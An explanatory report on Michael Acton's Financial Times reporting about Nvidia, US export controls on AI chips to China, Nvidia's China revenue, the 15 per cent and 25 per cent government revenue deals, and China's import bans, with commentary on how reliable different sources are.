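# Michael Acton's Financial Times reporting on Nvidia, AI chips and export controls

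## Michael Acton's career and the chip export rules

Michael Acton is a San Francisco correspondent for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. He has reported on Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, and on the US export controls that limit sales of those chips to China. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries, or allow it only under a licence. From 2022 to early 2025 the US government tightened its chip controls repeatedly, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that Chinese customers could still buy.

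### From Brussels to San Francisco

Acton came to the subject through regulation. *FT hires Acton to cover Apple* (Roush, 2023) reports that he has a degree in history and French from University College London and Paris IV Sorbonne and another in international relations and politics from Cambridge. His early jobs included a traineeship at the French National Assembly and a post as policy analyst at the consultancy Inline Policy, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He first wrote for the FT as its Nico Colchester fellow in Brussels, covering EU politics. One of the fellowship's two awards sends a British or Irish applicant to the FT in continental Europe, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

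He then joined MLex, a news service that covers regulation. He spent three years in its Brussels bureau reporting on big tech, Brexit and bailouts, and moved to San Francisco in 2020. He left in October 2023, as Roush (2023) noted in *Senior correspondent Acton departs MLex*, and the FT hired him the next month to cover Apple.

When the FT enlarged its San Francisco bureau in March 2024, it made Acton the correspondent for Apple and other hardware manufacturers, with a brief that included data privacy, corporate taxes and US-China relations. Roush's *FT expands its San Francisco operation* (2024) reports that the semiconductor industry went to the new bureau chief, Stephen Morris. By August 2025 Acton was also writing about chip licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites two FT articles on Nvidia's China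 sales by Demetri Sevastopulo and Acton, dated 8 and 10 August.

### What an AI chip does, and why governments want to control it

Most of Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally built to draw images. A GPU does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which AI developers need both to train a model and to run the finished model for users (inference). Large models need many chips working together. The speed of such a cluster depends on how fast each chip does arithmetic, reads its own memory (memory bandwidth) and passes data to its neighbours (interconnect bandwidth). US officials have at various times limited each of these speeds, and a chip that is slow in one respect can still be fast in another.

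The US case for control is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. When it announced the first general chip rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it argued that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, to speed up military decisions and logistics, and to watch its own citizens. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that developers train AI models on these chips, and that the models can then help to design and operate weapons. Officials also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. If that policy works as they describe, a sale to a civilian company gives little assurance about where the computing power ends up.

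Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of this period, has long argued the opposite. He says the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Supporters of the controls reply that American chips fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill. The Congressional Research Service notes that China was already pursuing technological self-reliance, and in 2014 set a goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. This weakens Huang's argument but does not refute it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much faster Chinese companies develop their own chips when they cannot buy Nvidia's, and how much computing power they lose in the meantime.

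### How a licence requirement works

An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer. BIS can require licences across the whole industry by publishing a rule with technical limits. It can also require them of a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described as a tool that BIS rarely uses. BIS bases the letter on a finding of unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a military user, either directly or through diversion, meaning resale or shipment to a buyer whom the rules exclude.

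The effect of a licence requirement depends on the standard officials apply to applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they start from refusal but may still approve individual cases, so even this is not quite a ban. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no presumption either way. A change in the standard can therefore open or close the trade even if the published limits stay the same.

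Officials can also attach conditions. The fullest example concerns the H200, a powerful chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China in return for a 25 per cent share for the government, as the legal news service JD Supra records. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau moved such chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter certifies a long list of facts:

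- American customers will face no delay because of the Chinese orders.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in the bureau's press release, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

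### The rules from 2022 to April 2025

The first step came on 26 August 2022, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of expected sales for the quarter was at risk. On 7 October BIS extended similar controls to all exporters.

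The word "both" mattered a great deal. For arithmetic, BIS uses a score that it now calls total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

The A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score under the 2022 export rule was 312 × 16 = 4,992. This exceeded the limit of 4,800, but a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The A800 could still perform as many operations a second as the A100.

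*The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. It also says the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800 and H20 chips. That is good evidence that a slower link did not prevent serious work, although it cannot show what DeepSeek could have done with the full H100.

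The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023, when it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping interconnect speed from the test. A score of 4,800 was then enough by itself to require a licence. A chip with a score of only 1,600 also needed one if its "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, reached 5.92. Officials wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a forbidden large one, and said that the new test would catch the A800 and H800, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The same package required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For some chips just below the limits, exporters had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

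Companies had complained that the 2022 rule was too complex and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had consulted industry too little before issuing it. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would take the business. The bureau simplified some of the calculations but defended acting quickly, writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

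Analysts took the 2023 rule as a warning to chip designers. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summed up the message on chips for the Chinese market as "don't even bother", since the rules would be extended to cover them. Nvidia still announced the H20 in November 2023, along with two smaller chips, the L20 and L2.

The H20 is a modified H100 with fewer working cores and fast memory. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 2,370. That is less than half the licensing limit and just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required a notification. Nvidia had cut the processing power that the government measured, but the H20 kept much of what customers needed to run models because inference depends heavily on memory speed.

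For more than a year officials worked on other parts of the problem, and the H20 stayed on sale until the spring of 2025. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the type that the H20 uses. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing scheme to stop Chinese companies from obtaining computing power through third countries, which the Trump administration withdrew in May.

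In another letter, on 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Five days later it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". The official reason, according to Nvidia's filing as quoted by TipRanks, was that the chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer. (The Congressional Research Service's table dates this control to May, but the filing is closer to the event.) Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as a product Nvidia had "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs". Rhodium Group's prediction had come true after 17 months, by which time Nvidia had sold a great many H20s.

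### The chips compared

Three months later the administration reversed itself and said it would approve licences for the H20, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. By then Nvidia was already working on replacements. Five chips recur in the later reporting. No single number ranks them fairly, because the two RTX products combine a newer design, Blackwell, with slower memory than the H20's. The H200 can be compared with the H20, however. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, puts its processing power at over six times the H20's, and the BIS formula gives a similar ratio, with scores of about 15,800 for the H200 and 2,370 for the H20. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes the B30A, a Blackwell data-centre chip, as "considerably more capable" than the H20.

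| Chip | Power relative to the H20 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | The baseline: modest arithmetic, fast memory | US licence needed since April 2025; first licences in August 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D (also B40) | Newer design, slower memory | Nvidia built it to fit under the US limits; China's internet regulator effectively blacklisted it in September 2025 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Gaming card with slower memory | Nvidia built it to fit under the US limits, which exempt many consumer chips |
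| B30A | Considerably stronger | US licence needed |
| H200 | Over six times the processing power | US licence needed; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. According to Patience (2026) in the AI industry newsletter *No Leather Jacket Required*, Washington issued a further rule on 16 November 2026 restricting Chinese companies' rental of American chips in data centres.

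### Where a business reporter's facts come from

The public learned of the BIS letters of August 2022 and April 2025 because Nvidia told its investors, since BIS did not announce them as it does rules. Company filings are strong evidence for such facts because American securities law punishes false statements in them. But a company chooses the wording, and it discloses only what the law requires or what it wants investors to know.

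Readers of an on-record interview know who is speaking and can allow for the speaker's interest. When Huang criticises export controls, the quotation is good evidence of Nvidia's position but much weaker evidence about the Chinese chip industry.

When sources are unnamed, readers must rely more on the reporter, who knows the person's identity but withholds it, often using a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter". Readers cannot judge the source's motives, but they can consider how many people the reporter spoke to, whether the company declined to deny the story and, most importantly, what happened afterwards. Government records do not always show whether a report was accurate. The Congressional Research Service cited the two articles by Sevastopulo and Acton and one by CNBC for the terms of the August 2025 licences, and no official notice.

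A document that the reporter has seen, such as a contract or an internal memo, is stronger evidence than someone's memory of it. But if the newspaper does not publish the document, readers still rely on the reporter's choice of what to report from it and his judgement that it is genuine.

Court records are public, and they name companies, dates and shipments. The accusations in an indictment are still unproven, but a defendant who pleads guilty admits to them. In July 2025, for example, the American software company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, confirming that the sales had taken place.

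## Company results and interviews: Nvidia's growth and its lost China sales

### The forecast of November 2023

In November 2023, the month he joined the FT, Acton reported that Nvidia expected a "significant" fall in its China sales and that growth elsewhere would offset it. The October 2023 rule had just closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, explained the forecast in a letter to investors, quoted by Verdict. She wrote that sales of products that now needed a licence to China and the other affected countries had made up about 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue, which includes AI chips, over the past few quarters.

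Kress's forecast covered only one quarter. She said new chips for the Chinese market would not add much revenue in that time and that the company could not yet judge the long-term effect, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Warns Q4 Sales in China will Decline "Significantly"*. Nvidia's results had beaten expectations, but King (2023) wrote that investors received them coolly. The shares fell more than 6 per cent at one point in after-hours trading.

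The forecast was right for that quarter. Revenue in the three months to 28 January 2024 rose 265 per cent from a year earlier to $22.1 billion, including $18.4 billion from data centres. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Kress said growth was strong in every region except China. China's share of data-centre revenue had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune (2024), from as much as 25 per cent in earlier periods. Five per cent of $18.4 billion is about $0.9 billion, compared with $4.6 billion at 25 per cent.

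The following year looked very different. Nvidia's annual report, excerpted in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, sorts revenue by the country where the customer has its headquarters:

| Year ending in January | American customers | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $31.5bn | $12.3bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
| 2025 | $77.5bn | $25.0bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
| 2026 | $149.6bn | $19.7bn | $215.9bn | 9% |

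Chinese customers doubled their spending in the year after Acton's article, while the H20 was on sale, so the "significant" fall was real but short. Growth elsewhere far more than offset it. Annual revenue from American customers rose by $118 billion in two years, nearly five times what Chinese customers spent in their best year.

These figures cover gaming chips and other products as well as AI chips. Nvidia previously sorted revenue by shipping destination, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), but during the last of the three years it switched to sorting by the direct customer's headquarters. Under the new method, a Chinese company's order for delivery to Singapore counts as Chinese, but a chip that reaches a Chinese user through a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwanese. Neither method shows exactly how much computing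 power ends up in China.

### What the H20 licence rule cost

The government's letter of April 2025 stopped H20 sales with 18 days left in Nvidia's financial quarter. Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock, orders it had placed with suppliers and related reserves. Such a charge covers losses on goods that a company holds or has promised to buy, but excludes the sales it will miss.

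The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials, according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia reveals sales hit from US export curbs on China*. The results that Nvidia (2025) published on 28 May show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s during the quarter, before the rule took effect, and was then unable to ship another $2.5 billion. If it had shipped them, H20s would have brought in about 15 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

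The $4.5 billion charge and the $10.5 billion of missing sales can't be added to get a total loss, because some of the chips and parts Nvidia wrote off would have gone into those sales. Huang's estimate in May of about $15 billion was for lost revenue.

In July the administration promised to license the H20 after all. By late August it had issued licences for a "select number" of Chinese customers, but shipments had not resumed. Kress told analysts that Nvidia was waiting for a regulation to set out the terms, which included a 15 per cent payment to the US government. If that and other issues were settled, she said, the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter. Nvidia left these sales out of its $54 billion forecast, although many Wall Street estimates had included about $2 billion for China. The omission surprised some investors, and Gene Munster, a fund manager at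 Deepwater Asset Management, said he was "shocked".

This account comes from an FT article that the Irish Times reprinted as *Nvidia growth outlook hit by China uncertainty* (2025). The reprint has no byline, so this report credits the FT rather than Acton in particular. Acton and Sevastopulo shared the byline on the two earlier August articles.

The same article shows why Nvidia's H20 sales and its China sales should be counted separately. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to late July, but it sold $650 million of them to a customer outside China. It also took in $2.8 billion in other revenue from customers with billing addresses in China, half as much as in the previous quarter.

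Nvidia was wise to leave the H20 out of its forecast, because the July reversal in American policy restored almost none of the trade. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, sales of the chip were about $50 million in the quarter to October, one-fortieth of the low end of Kress's range. Nvidia later put its total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million.

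### The $5 trillion valuation and the latest results

On 29 October 2025, Nvidia became the first company with a market value of $5 trillion. It had passed $1 trillion in June 2023 and $4 trillion three months before, according to the BBC's *Nvidia hits new milestone as world's first $5tn company*. Smith (2025) reported in *Nvidia is officially the world's first $5 trillion company* that Huang was telling investors the company was on track for "half a trillion dollars" in revenue.

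The FT's article on the milestone attributed the rise partly to hopes of access to China, as did other newspapers. President Trump was travelling in Asia that week and had signalled that Nvidia would come up in trade talks with China. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Nightly as *Nvidia hits $5 trillion valuation as it consolidates power* (2025), linked the day's gain of almost 3 per cent to the prospect of a return to the Chinese market.

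Such explanations are weaker evidence than the price itself, because reporters can see that a share rose after some news but not why thousands of investors bought it. The hope was also premature. Three weeks later, Nvidia said that its data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil and that it expected no change in the current quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

Nvidia kept growing without those sales. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier and more than five times its revenue in the quarter Kress had forecast in 2023. Net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93 per cent of revenue, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) notes.

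For the next quarter, the company forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent, with none from data-centre processors in China. Nvidia had made the same assumption in its February and May 2026 forecasts. Leaving China out is partly a precaution, because Nvidia then cannot miss a forecast if either government delays a licence. The assumption is good evidence of what the company was willing to promise investors, but it does not prove that Nvidia would sell no chips there.

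### Chip plants, Intel, Arm and AMD

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them, so how fast it can replace Chinese customers depends on supply as well as demand. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 filing. The size of these commitments suggests that Nvidia is worried about running short of parts.

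Acton has covered several parts of this supply chain. In December 2024 he wrote about the construction of chip plants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States to reduce the country's dependence on factories in Asia.

A year later he wrote about a former chief executive of Intel, an American company that designs and manufactures chips. In February 2026 he wrote about Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to other chip companies. As with Huang's interviews, readers have to allow for the speaker's own interests. A former chief executive may be more candid than a serving one but still has a record to defend.

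AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, was in a similar position over China and struck a similar payment deal with the US government in August 2025. Outside China, it was trying to catch up by selling complete systems. It bought ZT Systems, which supplies computing equipment to the largest cloud providers, for its expertise in designing whole racks of servers, as ITPro's *AMD's ZT Systems acquisition primes it for a battle with Nvidia* explains. AMD planned to keep the designers and sell the manufacturing business. It hoped to win over the same cloud companies whose spending had made up for Nvidia's losses in China.

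### What Nvidia would have sold without the controls

Nvidia's filings are reliable on its sales, write-offs and guidance to investors, but they cannot show what it would have sold under different export rules, although the company has produced some estimates.

The $2.5 billion of missed sales in April 2025 is the most reliable of these figures, because it covers less than three weeks. The $8 billion for the following quarter is less certain, because Chinese customers may have bought early in expectation of new controls, in which case their orders would have slowed anyway. By late August Beijing was also pushing back against Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, so nobody can attribute the whole loss in later quarters to US export controls.

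Nvidia's executive pay plan contains another estimate of the lost sales. After the H20 controls, the top revenue goal for the year fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag. The $30 billion cut is close to the $26.5 billion implied by the company's other figures, which were $2.5 billion for the first quarter and $8 billion for each of the remaining three. But a lower goal is easier for executives to reach, so they had no reason to object to a high estimate.

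Nvidia's revenue that year was $215.9 billion, well above even the original goal. How much the export controls cost it depends on whether it could have made more chips. If it could have, Chinese sales would have added to that total, and the loss was roughly what Nvidia says. If its suppliers were already working at their limit, filling Chinese orders would have left fewer chips for American customers, and the true loss was smaller. The US government took the second possibility seriously enough to make H200 exporters certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. Nvidia's accounts cannot resolve the question because they do not show which orders it would have turned away.

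### Huang's market-share figures

Huang has often cited Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to show how much the controls have hurt the company. In May 2025 he said it had fallen from almost 95 per cent at the start of the Biden administration to 50 per cent. Later that year he said it had fallen to zero.

To calculate its market share, Nvidia has to estimate the sales of Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, and its filings contain no such figures for investors to check. The result also depends on whether the market includes chips that Chinese technology companies design for their own use, smuggled Nvidia chips, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each of these choices could change the result substantially.

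Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled between the years ending in January 2024 and January 2025, so the fall in its market share to 50 per cent doesn't mean that its sales fell. The two figures could both be true if the Chinese market grew faster than Nvidia's sales there. In that case, Nvidia was losing share of a fast-growing market, which is a much milder complaint than falling sales.

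The claim of a zero share has better support. Nvidia's H20 sales were only $50 million in a quarter when its total revenue was $57 billion, so its share was close to zero whatever the size of the market. But the figure applies only to new AI chips that Nvidia sells legally into China. Chinese customers of all kinds spent $19.7 billion with the company in the year to January 2026, and they could still use the Nvidia chips they had bought earlier.

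Huang used these figures to argue against the controls, so he had an interest in showing a steep decline. To check the 95 and 50 per cent shares, an outsider would need independent estimates of Chinese chip production and Chinese data centres' purchases. Even accurate shares would not show how much of the decline the controls caused, since Chinese manufacturers were improving their chips and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy them.

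## Unnamed officials and documents: the revenue share, the H200 and China's import ban

### The 15 per cent revenue share

On 10 August 2025 Demetri Sevastopulo and Acton reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, and was a condition of export licences the government had granted the week before. Officials had not yet decided how to use the money. The FT relied on unnamed sources, including a US official, according to Capital Brief's *Trump administration to take 15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip revenues*. Huang had agreed to the deal at a White House meeting with Trump the previous Wednesday, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (2025).

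Other newsrooms soon reported the same story. Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the matter (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). A US official confirmed the terms to the Associated Press but asked for anonymity because the government had not formally announced the policy (AP News, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*). The same official may have spoken to the FT, Bloomberg and AP, so their reports were not necessarily independent confirmations. Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference on Monday 11 August (AP News, 2025, *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales*). Nvidia did not deny it, saying in a statement, "We follow rules the US government sets" (quoted in Valverde, 2025, *US to Claim 15% of Nvidia, AMD China AI Chip Sales Revenue*).

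Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of China AI chip sales* reported criticism from two industry analysts. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research worried about the precedent of a "pay-to-play" system, and Jack Gold of J. Gold Associates called the payment "pretty much extortion".

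Gold also asked why security had mattered so much before. The government had stopped H20 sales in April because the chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer, and a payment to the US Treasury does nothing to prevent that. If officials had separately decided the H20 was safe enough to sell, it is hard to see why they still required a licence, except to raise money.

The payment was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The government's best defence is probably that the companies agreed to pay, which would make the 15 per cent part of a deal rather than a tax. But Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China without a licence, so it had little freedom to refuse. The constitutional clause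 may not apply to chips that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to China, but the ban on licence fees does not depend on where the chips are shipped from. Somebody would have to challenge the payment in court, however, and the two companies with the clearest grounds to sue wanted the licences.

Nvidia was uneasy about the arrangement. Kress told analysts in late August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent. In a filing quoted by Fortune, the company warned that any request for a percentage of revenue might expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

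Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter, which would have made the government's 15 per cent share $300 million to $750 million. It sold only about $60 million under the August licences, and the share of that would be $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid even that. Sevastopulo and Acton reported the agreement correctly, but it hardly came into operation.

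### The H200, from approval to first deliveries

According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump called the government's 25 per cent share a tariff when he approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, and the government collected it as one. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips first enter the United States for required laboratory tests, so Nvidia owes a 25 per cent import tariff on them.

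This route avoids some of the problems of the H20 deal. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the customs service already has a way to collect them. A critic could still argue that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to leave again amounts to an export tax.

After the announcement, Acton reported Huang as saying that production was "fired up" and that only the "last details" remained. But in early February 2026 Acton and colleagues reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that a State Department review was holding up the licences nearly two months after Trump's approval. Chinese customers were not ordering H200s until they knew whether they would get licences and on what conditions. According to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor the State Department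 immediately responded to its request for comment.

The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because Nvidia can start production before it has a licence. But they would have given readers very different expectations, and later events fit the unnamed sources' account better. In late February the assistant secretary for export enforcement told a House committee that China had received no H200s, according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). This on-record statement confirmed the lack of deliveries but not the FT's explanation for it.

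In February, the US government granted Nvidia a licence to export small amounts of H200s to specific customers. Nvidia then told investors that it had earned nothing from the programme and still did not know whether China would let the chips in.

That winter, while the administration was reopening H200 sales, members of Congress were increasingly interested in limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think-tank memo, argued that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted to achieve.

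By May, the US government had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Nvidia had shipped nothing (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). Two months later, the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

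ByteDance and Tencent received the first large deliveries of H200s in August 2026, after Beijing loosened its import block, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the US licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, while other reports put the cap at 75,000. For ten buyers, the total would be 1 million or 750,000 chips. In practice the Chinese limit mattered more, because the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Much of it was to stay in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware says lacks the electricity to run the chips.

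### The Hong Kong stockpile and the halt in shipments

In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One person said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months, and three said small quantities had passed through intermediaries. Nvidia, four Chinese technology companies and two Chinese government bodies did not respond to requests for comment.

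Less than two weeks later, on 17 November, Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales included the whole stockpile, Nvidia received roughly $4,000 a chip at most.

The $2.4 billion is far too little to cover a stockpile of 600,000 chips. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Even the older price works out at around $37,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. At that price $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, or somewhat more if Nvidia charged less for the chip alone. This fits the reported deliveries of 10,000 per company quite well. Nvidia may not have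 counted most of the stored chips as sales by 25 October, or the two sources may have overestimated their number.

A 25% cut of the $2.4 billion in H200 sales would give the government $600 million, although the actual tariff depends on the value declared at customs.

In August Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the quarter in which it made these sales, so the same omission in November did not mean that the trade was over. But Kress, then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, also told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China.

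Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Several reasons are plausible. Beijing was already refusing most deliveries, the US government had issued its new rule on overseas data centres the day before, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the call. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as Nvidia choosing to give up the trade rather than keep testing Washington's patience. That may be right, but Nvidia could also have stopped because its customers could not import the chips they had already bought.

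Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and that access to its chips inside China was still uncertain two days later. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told them that Nvidia would "double down on compliance" to avoid looking too close to China.

### The RTX 5090D V2 and China's other limits

Beijing had also blocked weaker Nvidia products. On 19 May 2026 Zijing Wu and Acton reported that China had barred imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card Nvidia had launched in August 2025. Nvidia marketed the card to gamers and 3D animators. AI developers had also been buying it because they could not get the H200, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*.

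This story had the strongest sourcing of Acton's three. The FT cited two people with knowledge of the matter and a document confirming that the card was on a list of banned goods at Chinese customs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

The document is good evidence of what officials banned and when, but not of their motive. China added the card to the list on 15 May, while Huang was in Beijing with Trump's delegation (Trivium China, *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips*, 2026). Huang was a late addition to the trip and joined Trump's plane in Alaska, so the officials who prepared the ban may not have known that he was coming. The ban may therefore not have been the deliberate snub that its date suggests.

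The ban followed other Chinese measures against chips that Washington allowed. When the H20 became available again in the summer of 2025, the Chinese government required a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy domestic chips in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. In September Beijing found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. Days later, the FT reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, placed the order in the context of progress by Chinese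 chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

One reason China turns chips away despite being short of computing power is the risk of dependence. Washington stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, and a Chinese company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips is exposed to such reversals. Another reason is industrial policy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. Chinese chipmakers need customers to pay for their next designs, and most of those customers would choose Nvidia if they could.

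In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. According to AsiaOne's account of the report, total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. This is a sensible way to ration foreign chips, because Chinese chips are weakest at training. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Inference is easier to move to domestic chips, so a ban on a gaming card that companies use for AI harms China less than a ban on the H200.

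The policy still puts a heavy burden on Chinese AI companies. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia supplied 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huang claimed a zero share late that year, after most of the sales had stopped. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to Kok and colleagues.

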